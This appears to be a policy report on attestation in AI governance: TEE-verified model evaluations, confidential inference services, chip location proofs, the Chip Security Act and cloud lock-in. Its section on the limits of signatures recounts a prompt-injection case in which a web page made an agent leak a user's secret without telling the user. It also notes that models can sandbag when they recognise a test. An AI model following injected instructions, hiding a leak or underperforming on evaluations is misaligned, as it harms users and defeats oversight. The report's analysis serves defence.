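The regulator can now check the signature, confirm that the image was the approved one, and compare the hash of the test with the hash of the version it agreed to. It also has to compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model the developer sells. Without this check, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and offer its customers a different one.

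Schnabl and colleagues handle this by running the commercial service in a TEE as well. The TEE loads the developer's model, computes its hash, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each customer then receives a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer could send the statement to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

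A prototype built on Nitro Enclaves used the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Enclaves cannot use a GPU and have little memory, so the model had to be compressed to 4-bit weights. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| | Enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
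|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

According to the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's conclusion gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Even in the enclave, a test that used a million tokens would cost only $58. Time is a bigger problem, because the enclave would need more than six days for that test and the GPU less than an hour and a half. Schnabl and colleagues think a version using confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they left this for later work.

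The design includes an optional step in which a TEE compresses the developer's model and signs a statement linking the two versions, so the developer can test the small one and sell the large one. The signature proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed Llama scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the full version did on a GPU, though compression may not explain the whole gap because the two set-ups also handled different lengths of text. On a test for dangerous knowledge, a lower score would make the full model look safer than it is, so a regulator would be wise to insist on testing the version that customers use.

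A developer might also run the test several times and hide bad results. The TEE publishes its own score, but whoever controls the machine can prevent that by disconnecting the machine from the network or switching it off. The regulator could discourage this by numbering the attempts in advance and treating a missing result as a failure.

Some models can deliberately do badly when they recognise a test. Attestation shows that the developer didn't tamper with the questions or the score, but not whether the model did its best. It also covers only what the TEE measured. If the developer sells the model as an agent with web access and a long memory, testing the weights alone may reveal little about how the product behaves.

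The UK AI Security Institute had already tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The aim was to let the institute test a model without seeing its weights or showing Anthropic the questions. The pilot is evidence that a government evaluator and a frontier developer can agree on such a procedure and run it. But it used a small public model in place of Claude and public data in place of the institute's own tests, so it provides little evidence about speed or security with a model that needs many GPUs, or about whether either side would trust the method with its real secrets.

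Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future AI laws might endorse or encourage techniques like theirs, partly because developers, rather than underfunded regulators, would pay for the tests. Encouraging them seems about right for now. A law requiring this kind of proof in 2025 would have relied on a technique that its inventors had shown only on a small model, running at fewer than two tokens a second.

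### Which AI services customers can check

Renting a confidential virtual machine takes some expertise, and most customers instead send prompts to a finished AI service. Until recently, few of these services let customers check anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy published in September, rates twenty ways to govern AI models in use. It classes attestation of a model in a TEE as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but companies would need roughly two or three years to integrate or scale it.

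The rating is based on company documents as of 22 May 2026. At that point, Google and Amazon offered TEEs to customers who rented machines, but not to customers of their AI services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential service. Ansari concludes that the obstacle was the companies' product decisions, because the technology lacked nothing essential.

The taxonomy leaves out Azure on the grounds that its OpenAI service is mostly OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls around it. This is reasonable for most of the twenty mechanisms but unfortunate for attestation, because Microsoft had announced a confidential AI service in 2024, initially for transcribing speech. Several other companies have taken steps in this area since May.

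| Service | What customers can check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A TEE-based service, in early testing with a few customers since November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No public product; a research design from 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI | Nothing through the AI service as of May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing through the AI service as of May 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | A confidential service announced in 2024 |
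| Cohere | A TEE-based version of its private service, since September 2026 |
| Phala, NEAR AI and Venice | TEE-based access to open models |

OpenAI's change is the most important. Altman announced on 25 November that the company had begun testing Private Inference, which handles customers' data in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The product is in alpha and has no published price (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*). OpenAI pairs it with an automated safety review of conversations, so its staff can investigate misuse without reading them.

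Anthropic has taken a different approach for now. Its *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches a system that would protect both the customer's data and the model's weights, but the product the company announced in September 2026 stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, according to 凤凰网. This gives customers more control over stored data, but does not by itself provide a signed statement about which model is running.

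Cohere, a Canadian AI company, extended confidential computing to its Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate copy of the service. It also plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors can check whether the software records or leaks data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). A regulator would find the published software more useful than the encryption itself, because a hash only identifies a program, and somebody still has to read the program to know what it does.

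Apple, Google and Meta also run private AI clouds, according to the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. So "near-term" was a fair description of the large commercial services in May, but adoption now seems to be moving faster than that. A regulator could probably require attestation from providers of small or medium-sized models now. For the largest models, it would have to wait for the results of OpenAI's test.

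### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation can show that a machine loaded a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an AI agent inside a TEE. A user told the agent a secret and asked it not to share it, then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another address, and the agent followed them. It told the user only the opening hours. The approved software was running throughout, so the attestation would have been valid before and after the leak.

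The proposed remedy is to make the software record what it sends out, to whom and why, before sending it. This added about 0.4 percent to the agent's total time on a set of 723 tasks. The record would not have prevented the leak, but the user could have found out about the leak from it. An AI rule could use a similar record, for example to show whether a model's weights had left the protected area, but the regulator would first have to approve software that keeps such a record.

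Commercial services had security failures in November 2026. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that a breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed its protections. OpenRouter, a marketplace that had supplied most of Phala's traffic and was still listed as a partner on its product page, disconnected Phala. At another provider, NEAR AI, attackers got in through flaws in the software inside the TEE. The hardware there worked as its makers promised, and its signature would still have matched the approved but vulnerable program.

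Reading the source code helps, but it is hard to do well. An outside group had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July and had warned about part of the weakness by August, but it missed the steps that attackers later combined. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in Venice's encryption. The only professional audit of these systems that Miller knows of was done in 2025 and covered software that all three companies rely on. A hyperscaler would presumably spend more on security than these small companies, but its software would also be larger and often closed to outsiders.

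The reference values can be wrong too. Someone has to decide which hashes stand for acceptable software, and a verifier will approve a bad program if its hash is on the list. Shiina and colleagues leave this decision to users who read the published code or to auditors they trust. The list also needs constant updating, because every security fix changes the hash. If the regulator is slow to approve updates, operators must either run vulnerable software or fail the check. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private computing team, includes software updates among the unsolved problems in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. If the cloud company supplies the reference values and runs the verifier, it is largely checking itself. Independent verification services could take over part of the job.

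Publishing the values in a log makes it harder to change them unnoticed, but the log's operator could show one version to the regulator and another to customers. Shiina and colleagues note that both versions could pass their own integrity checks. To detect this, the log's readers must compare what they have seen, or trusted software must tie each machine to a single log.

A hash may also be too general to answer the regulator's question. Developers train recommendation systems and language models with many of the same software libraries. If the TEE measures only the libraries, the two jobs will produce identical reports. To distinguish them, the TEE would also have to measure the training program and its settings, and someone would have to work out in advance which settings were acceptable. Researchers change these settings constantly, so requiring approval for each change would greatly slow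 ordinary work.

A report from one machine also provides no information about machines that did not send one. Suppose a developer has 12,000 GPUs, declares 10,000 and uses the rest for a secret project. The regulator will receive 10,000 genuine reports. To find the other 2,000 GPUs, it would need a separate count from sales records, electricity use or inspections, and a way to locate each chip. Attestation is therefore most useful for rules that make something conditional on proof, such as permission to sell a model, and much less useful for proving that nobody broke a ban.

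Ansari assesses the twenty mechanisms against different kinds of opponent and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI service itself. Attestation works better when the provider is cooperative and the regulator mainly wants to catch mistakes, such as accidentally releasing a different version of a model from the one that was tested.

### Whole training clusters

The published experiments described here all ran on one GPU or none. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues cited the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on confidential computing. Hardware has improved since. NEAR AI appears to split at least one model across four GPUs inside a TEE, judging by the name of a production file that Miller links to. In January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that extends confidential computing across 72 GPUs, their companion processors and the fast links between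 them.

A frontier training run needs far more than one rack. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 racks, and each rack could send a valid report. But the regulator would also want to know that the racks were working on the same job, that no undeclared machine had joined the network, and that the model saved at the end came from the approved program. The software on each rack could check neighbouring racks before exchanging data with them, and record a hash each time it saved the model. The software would have to do this for months while parts failed and engineers replaced them.

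No company appears to have publicly demonstrated this for a frontier training run. A government can now ask for signed evidence about individual machines, and may soon be able to ask for it about individual racks, but it would still depend on the operator's records for the cluster as a whole.

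## Proving where the hardware is

The processor running a confidential virtual machine can sign a report that proves it is genuine and lists the software it loaded. But it has no reliable way to determine its location, so the report does not show whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in the operator's garage. A regulator needs to know the location partly because export rules depend on the country a chip is in, and partly because the report can be trusted only if the people with physical access to the machine can be.

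People with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys cheaply. Anyone who holds such a key can sign an attestation report for software that never ran. Intel and AMD encrypt memory, which stops some simpler physical attacks, but neither guarantees protection against active tampering with the hardware. A hospital that rents confidential computing therefore relies on the cloud company's physical security as well as on the chip. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) points out that the report does not name the company hosting the machine, so an outside user cannot judge the risk of a physical attack.

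### A second signature from the data centre

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed remedy, which adds a signature that traces back to the data centre's owner. The researchers designed it mainly for cryptocurrency services, whose users often don't know who runs the server that holds their money and have no reason to trust that person.

The design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is separate from the main processor and already present in many servers. The TPM stores hashes of the software that the server loads, and can sign them with a key that traces back to the chip's permanent identity. The cloud company would issue a certificate for that identity, in effect promising that the TPM is in a server in one of its buildings.

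In the stronger version, a customer rents a whole physical server (called "bare metal") and installs its own software:

1. As the server starts, the hardware measures the software beneath the confidential virtual machine and stores the hashes in the TPM.
2. That software includes a virtual TPM, which creates a signing key for the virtual machine to use. The key works only while the stored hashes match the approved ones. The physical TPM signs a statement that vouches for the key.
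3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the key into its own attestation report, which it can trace back to Intel.
4. The verifier sends a random number and receives both reports. It checks that they are fresh, that they refer to the same key and that their measurements agree. It then follows one chain of certificates to Intel and the other to the cloud company.

The last two steps are meant to defeat what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. An operator could run the virtual machine on its own premises and forward every request for the TPM to an honest server at Google. Both reports would be genuine, but they would come from different machines. In the new design, the Google server's key works only with approved software. An operator who alters that software so that it answers for a machine elsewhere changes the hashes and can no longer use the key. The cloud company's certificate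 identifies the particular server, since two servers with identical software produce identical hashes.

A weaker version exists for ordinary rented virtual machines. The cloud company both runs the virtual TPM and issues the certificate, so the verifier has to trust the company's honesty where the bare-metal version relies on hardware.

### What the proof covers

Rezabek and colleagues prove their result by comparing the design with an imaginary machine that always reports its location truthfully. They show that no outside observer could tell the two apart, even if an attacker controls all the software beneath the virtual machine and every message passing through it. If the verifier accepts the evidence, both reports came from the same physical machine, which the cloud company has certified.

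The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, that Intel and the maker of the TPM are honest, that the chips have no undiscovered flaws, and that the server was sound when it reached the data centre. Someone must also erase the sensitive keys when the server leaves. Otherwise, a company could buy a retired Google server and keep producing evidence that the server was still at Google.

The mathematical proof covers attacks made only through software, while the cloud company's promise covers attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. This split is sensible because a signature can't stop anyone from opening a server, but a regulator shouldn't treat the proof as evidence that nobody has opened one.

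Rezabek and colleagues ran each operation 500 times and put the total time for the check at roughly 0.6 seconds. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its report, Google Cloud took about 0.05 seconds to produce the Intel attestation, and comparing the two took about 0.2 seconds. The physical TPM needed about 0.55 seconds, and Intel attestation on a local bare-metal server took 1.1 seconds, so the stronger version might take nearly two seconds if the steps ran one after another. Either delay is negligible in a training run that lasts months, and a regulator could repeat the check every hour to catch later changes to the host's software.

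The prototype lacks some things an AI regulator would need. It covers Intel's main processors but not the GPUs that do most of the AI work, so the regulator would also have to rely on the link between processor and GPU. AMD's processors do not yet provide all the measurements that the design needs. The evidence also identifies the provider more directly than the location. The certificates for virtual TPMs often include the cloud region, but Rezabek and colleagues treat this as a privacy problem and suggest ways for a customer to prove that it uses an approved cloud without revealing which one. A bank might welcome that, but an official enforcing export rules would want the certificates to keep the region.

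### Is the data centre a disinterested party?

The design treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. Put as a condition, the provider stays honest as long as:

gain from cheating < chance of discovery × loss if discovered

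For a bank's customers, this is plausible. A cloud company could learn something by breaking into the bank's server, but probably nothing worth risking the rest of its business for. The bank would also have good reason to investigate a suspected leak and complain about it.

The condition is harder to satisfy when a regulator wants to check an AI developer. Suppose Anthropic wanted to hide a prohibited training run on Amazon's machines. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, so it would profit if the run produced a better model. Discovery would also be less likely, because no customer would be harmed and both companies would want to keep the run secret. If the news did come out, Amazon's other customers might be less alarmed than if Amazon had stolen a bank's data, although they would learn that it was willing to falsify evidence.

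A provider that competes with its customer has a different incentive, which is to steal the customer's model weights. Google, for example, could gain a lot from seeing a rival's. But the customer would be looking for signs of theft and could take a contract worth many billions of dollars elsewhere. Anthropic already rents from Google and Amazon despite this risk, so reputation and contracts probably deter theft to some extent. They would do much less to deter a fraud that the provider and customer committed together.

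The premise fails when the provider is under inspection, as Microsoft would be if it trained a model in its own data centre. The second signature could still help catch an outsider who had broken into Microsoft's software, but it would add no independent evidence about Microsoft.

An honest cloud company may still have dishonest employees. A technician who accepts a bribe doesn't bear the loss to Amazon's reputation. Cloud companies guard against this with cameras, access logs and rules that require two people to be present, but an auditor would have to establish how strong those controls are.

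### Identical chips, unequal evidence

If a regulator accepts location evidence only from recognised clouds, a developer that owns its chips will have a harder time proving where they are than one that rents the same chips from such a cloud. Suppose one developer rents 5,000 H200s from Google and another buys 5,000 for its own building. Both can produce Nvidia's attestation, but only the first can add a third party's certificate that the machines are in a guarded data centre. The second could issue its own certificate, but it would be vouching for itself. A small GPU cloud could vouch for its customers' machines, but a regulator that had never heard of it would give its certificate little weight.

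Size alone does not determine who can offer this evidence. Rezabek and colleagues looked at which clouds had the necessary Intel features:

| Provider | Ordinary virtual machine | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | No |
| Amazon Web Services | No | No |
| IBM Cloud | Partly | No |
| OVH | No | Partly |

AWS, the largest provider, could offer neither version of the design because it did not sell virtual machines with Intel's technology. The design does not use Amazon's own system, Nitro, because no other cloud offers it. OVH, a much smaller French company, was closer to offering the bare-metal version than AWS or Microsoft. Even Google would have to agree to issue certificates in the form the design requires.

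One answer to the competition worry is to let any operator become a recognised one. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify hardware on a company's own premises, using enclosures that reveal tampering and records from intrusion detectors. They compare this to Apple's programme for checking the hardware in its private AI cloud. Intel has also developed signed endorsements that link a processor to the organisation that owns it, which could in principle work for small owners as well as large ones. These endorsements establish ownership, but a regulator would still need to know how well the owner guards the building.

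Certification is a good answer in principle, and it would also address the conflict of interest, since an outside authority could certify Amazon's buildings too. But somebody has to create that authority, and the cost of enclosures and audits would fall hardest on small operators, as with Microsoft's proposed licence. Self-hosting developers would still be a harder case, because the people with the strongest motive to defeat the seals would be in the building every day. A regulator might reasonably ask for more frequent inspections there, but it should ask the same of a hyperscaler that trains its own models.

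### Measuring distance by delay

A government that only wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China can use a simpler method. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

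If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can slow a reply down but can't make the signal travel faster. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near an approved place, but a slow reply could mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is congested.

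The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait, or a guarded data centre from a warehouse down the road. The verifier also needs trusted servers fairly close to the sites it wants to check.

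Measuring signal delay does not remove the problem of physical access either. The verifier identifies the chip only by its signature, so anyone who had extracted the chip's key could send the reply from another computer. Signal delay is useful for export enforcement, but a regulator worried about tampering still needs to know who guards the machine.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, already uses this method. It assesses location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also lets customers monitor the health of their GPUs and check their integrity cryptographically. The software is free and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about the number in one very large training cluster.

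On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for GPU clouds based outside the US, but gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into audits by BIS. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which can settle questions that a 20-mile estimate can't. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region must reportedly join the monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

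A chip supplier can impose such a condition much faster than Congress can pass a law. But the requirement exempts GPU clouds based in the United States. It also gives Nvidia a role in monitoring companies that depend on it for future chips. Those companies would find it hard to refuse, even if they disliked letting a supplier collect data about their machines.

Some buyers would accept the tracking if it sped up approval. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, called the new measures "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get chips. He was more worried about a whole region being treated as suspect. Foreign clouds seem to have disliked a separate Nvidia demand more. Udinmwen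 (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia set a 51 percent threshold for their revenue from outside China, and quotes the reaction that this would "definitely hurt business".

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to mandate that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the mandate, and requires only techniques that are feasible at enactment.

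The bill allows other kinds of checks besides a device inside the chip. Commerce could choose inspections, statements from companies or signals that show a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These would provide very different levels of assurance, since an inspector can see the actual racks but a company's statement is only as reliable as the company. Rehman, who reports having no legal background, makes the fair practical criticism that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and an operator who knows the date can rearrange the building beforehand. Visits at random or short notice would be better, with regular signals from the chips in between.

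The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, so the claim rests on his recollection. Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible, but the association could still be right that a tool for cooperative customers would perform badly against smugglers.

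Nvidia has objected more firmly to remote shutdown. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). That position is compatible with location checks, since software can report where a chip is without being able to turn it off.

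By late November 2026, Nvidia was asking Congress to put the new remote access rules into law and to decide which chips could go to countries of concern. This was a marked change from the year before, when it had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia was under pressure over reports that its best chips had reached China. It had also told investors to expect no revenue from there, so it had less to lose from stricter controls.

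As of 4 December, the Act was close to passing but not yet law. In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export control measures, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good, though negotiators could still change the text.

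Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not appear to have taken a public position on it. The March version covers any designated chip exported to a foreign country, so their data centres abroad would need a security mechanism too. That is broader than Nvidia's requirement and treats American and foreign operators more equally. The three companies could probably comply easily if Commerce chose inventories and audits, because they already need to know which servers are in which buildings.

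## How compliance can make it costly to change provider

If a developer can prove where its chips are only because Google confirms the data center's location, it loses that proof when it moves to another cloud. Much of the other evidence that a regulator accepts may depend on the provider in the same way. Everything the customer has to replace makes switching more expensive, and a provider has less reason to keep its prices down when its customers can't easily leave.

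### What a customer has to redo

Suppose a company rents 2,000 GPUs from Microsoft's Azure. An AI rule requires it to identify itself, run its models in confidential virtual machines and keep records for inspectors, and it has met these duties with Azure's own tools. If it moves to AWS, it will have several jobs to do:

| What the company has built | What it must do on leaving |
|---|---|
| Attestation policies | Rewrite the rules that list acceptable software, and get the new measurements approved |
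| Audit records | Export the old logs, keep them readable for as long as the law requires, and start new ones in another format |
| Identity files | Prove its ownership again to AWS, and rebuild the permissions that decide which staff and programs can reach the model |
| Certifications | Repeat the parts of each assessment that relied on Azure's certificates |
| Staff training | Teach engineers and compliance staff a new set of tools |
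| Permission to operate | Possibly stop the regulated work until the regulator accepts the new arrangement |

Copying an attestation policy to a new provider achieves little, because Azure's verifier and Amazon's key management service require different formats and check different measurements. The signatures also trace back to different companies, and a regulator that has accepted one chain of trust may not have accepted the other. A customer that ran its own verifier from the start would have less to change, though it would still need new reference values for the new provider's software.

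Logs are easy to copy but harder to preserve as evidence, because an inspector who reads them two years later will want to know that nobody edited them. If the customer relied on Azure's tamper-resistant storage to show this, a copy on the customer's own disks may be less convincing.

An AI developer that changes cloud provider could lose more from a gap in approval than from the rest of the move. A bank that changes provider can usually keep serving customers from the old cloud until the new one is ready. An AI developer could do the same if the rule let it hold two approvals at once. But if the regulator approved only one site at a time, the developer would have to stop selling its model while it waited for the new site's approval.

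### How much more a provider could charge

A simple model shows how these costs can affect prices. Suppose a rival offers the same service for a fixed price, and the customer's current provider charges *m* more per period. Leaving costs *S*, once. The discount factor *d* is how much the customer values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. If the customer stays forever, the extra payments are worth:

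m + dm + d²m + … = m ÷ (1 − d)

The customer leaves when this exceeds *S*, so the most that the provider can add per period is:

m = (1 − d) × S

Suppose the company would spend $3 million on rewriting software, repeating audits and retraining staff. It would also go three months without approval, losing $3 million in profit each month. Its total switching cost would then be $12 million. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the provider can charge up to $120,000 a month more than its rival before the company leaves.

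If the regulator instead lets the company get its new approval before giving up the old one, the company loses no sales but pays $1 million a month for a second set of machines during the three months. This halves its switching cost to $6 million and the maximum surcharge to $60,000, without any regulation of the provider.

The $120,000 matters more to customers with smaller bills. It is 2.4 percent of the bill for a customer that spends $5 million a month and 24 percent for one that spends $500,000. Many compliance costs are roughly fixed, so they could take up a much larger share of a small customer's spending.

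The model assumes that the customer needs the service forever. A customer with only *N* periods left has less time to recover the cost of moving, so the provider can charge it more:

m = (1 − d) × S ÷ (1 − dᴺ)

If a developer has 24 months left on a project and switching would cost $12 million, its provider can overcharge it by up to about $560,000 a month before switching becomes cheaper. A developer near the end of a project may therefore be easier to exploit than one planning to stay for a decade.

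The model leaves out competition for new customers. A provider that expects to earn an extra $120,000 a month from a customer can afford to offer up to $12 million in discounts or free credits to sign it up. Farrell and Klemperer's 2007 survey of the economics of lock-in describes this pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs. If providers compete hard enough at the start, the customer may pay no more in total. But a customer that signed its contract before the compliance rule existed faces a sudden rise in its switching cost, without having received a discount to make up for it.

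The model also assumes that a customer moves either all of its work or none. A customer with approved systems on two clouds can shift its next job to the cheaper one at little cost, which limits what either provider can charge. Long contracts can fix prices in advance, and a provider rarely knows a customer's switching cost precisely. So $120,000 is an upper limit on what the provider could gain from that switching cost, not a forecast.

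### How often customers leave

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority studied the cloud market for almost two years, using evidence from providers and customers. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. Large customers were more likely to use several clouds, but they generally spent most of their money with one.

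Satisfied customers also stay with their provider, so a low switching rate does not prove that customers are stuck. The investigation's other findings make lock-in a more likely explanation. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Customers had trouble comparing or combining services because features and interfaces differed between clouds, and their staff's skills did not transfer well. Many customers thought that the costs of switching, or of using several clouds, outweighed the benefits.

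Another obstacle was egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. The CMA found that these affected smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data the most. They are much less of a problem when moving an AI model. A model with a trillion parameters at 16-bit precision takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $180 to move at AWS's US list price of 9 cents a gigabyte. Even moving a petabyte of training data would cost around $54,000 with volume discounts, less than half a percent of the $12 million in the example.

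The CMA also decided that some practices often blamed for lock-in were harmless for now. Many customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount, but the CMA thought rivals could profitably compete against these deals. It reached a similar view on free credits but warned that they could become harmful if they grew.

It was more critical of how Microsoft licenses software such as Windows Server and SQL Server. AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for these products than some customers paid to use them on Azure. Customers who already owned a licence usually could not take it to AWS or Google, so they had to pay for the software again if they moved. A developer that changes provider might likewise have to pay for a second approval.

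British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5 percent above the competitive level, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. The 5 percent was only an illustration, though the £500 million figure is often cited as an estimate of the harm.

ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* quoted Microsoft's objections that the market had never been so dynamic and that the CMA had wrongly left Google out of its recommendations. Google's growth since then gives some support to the second objection.

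These findings are only indirect evidence about AI compliance. The 1 percent figure covers cloud customers in general and does not separate out those with heavy regulatory duties. The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers, and that the customers renting AI chips were few and mostly model developers. Their switching habits could easily differ from those of a supermarket with ten years of sales data on Azure.

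### What the British regulator did next

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. The board chose a lighter approach in March 2026. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists changes that the two companies had made or promised:

| | Microsoft | AWS |
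|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for free data transfer when leaving | 180 days, up from 60 | 180 days, up from 90 |
| Moving one service while keeping others | Also free | Also free |
| Transfers for customers using several clouds | At cost | At cost |
| Direct links to the other large clouds | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 | Google first, then Microsoft in summer 2026, with a free tier |
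| Requests from rivals for technical compatibility | New process within six months | Existing process |

Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026) notes that the commitments to the CMA are non-binding. However, both companies agreed to put the transfer terms in their British contracts, which strengthens customers' position. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that Microsoft extended free transfers to its faster private network, which previously cost extra.

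The longer window could help a regulated customer, since a new approval might well take more than 60 days. But Microsoft's 180-day window applies only to British customers using its British data centres, so a London developer that rents GPUs in Sweden for the cheap electricity would not qualify.

The CMA said in March that it still had to see whether the changes gave customers more choice, and promised to check in six months. In October, it found that the companies had cut switching fees but should do more, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026). Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reported that barriers remained to switching and to using several clouds.

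By November, the CMA was asking developers about their use of Kubernetes and tools for identity and access management, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). Access rules are particularly relevant to AI compliance because they determine who can open a file of model weights, so a regulator would probably want to inspect them. These rules are written differently on each cloud, and cutting transfer fees doesn't change that.

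The CMA handled Microsoft's licensing separately because it saw no material progress on it. It planned to open a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software. The consultation has since closed.

### The EU's switching rules

The European Union's Data Act, whose main provisions have applied since September 2025, already regulates how customers change cloud provider. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and must normally complete the move within another 30 days. It can take up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer can also ask for more time. Providers may charge no more than their costs for the move until 12 January 2027, and nothing from then on. They can still charge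 their costs for data transfers between clouds that a customer uses at the same time.

The Act has already affected what companies do. Microsoft and AWS based some of their changes in Britain on it, and AWS published a register of data export formats for more than 200 services. Google told the CMA that it had allowed 60 days for free switching partly to cover the Act's deadlines, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

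The Act lets customers take "digital assets" as well as their stored data, and its introductory text includes settings for security and access rights among those assets. A developer could therefore make a good case for taking its attestation policies and permissions, as well as its logs. Providers don't have to hand over trade secrets or weaken their own security, so the developer could not expect to receive the provider's signing keys.

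For basic infrastructure, the Data Act requires the old provider to take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new one. But comparable results may not satisfy an AI regulator, which would care about who signed the evidence and which measurements it had approved. The Act sets no deadline for that regulator, so a customer could complete its move in three months and then wait another six for permission to run its model.

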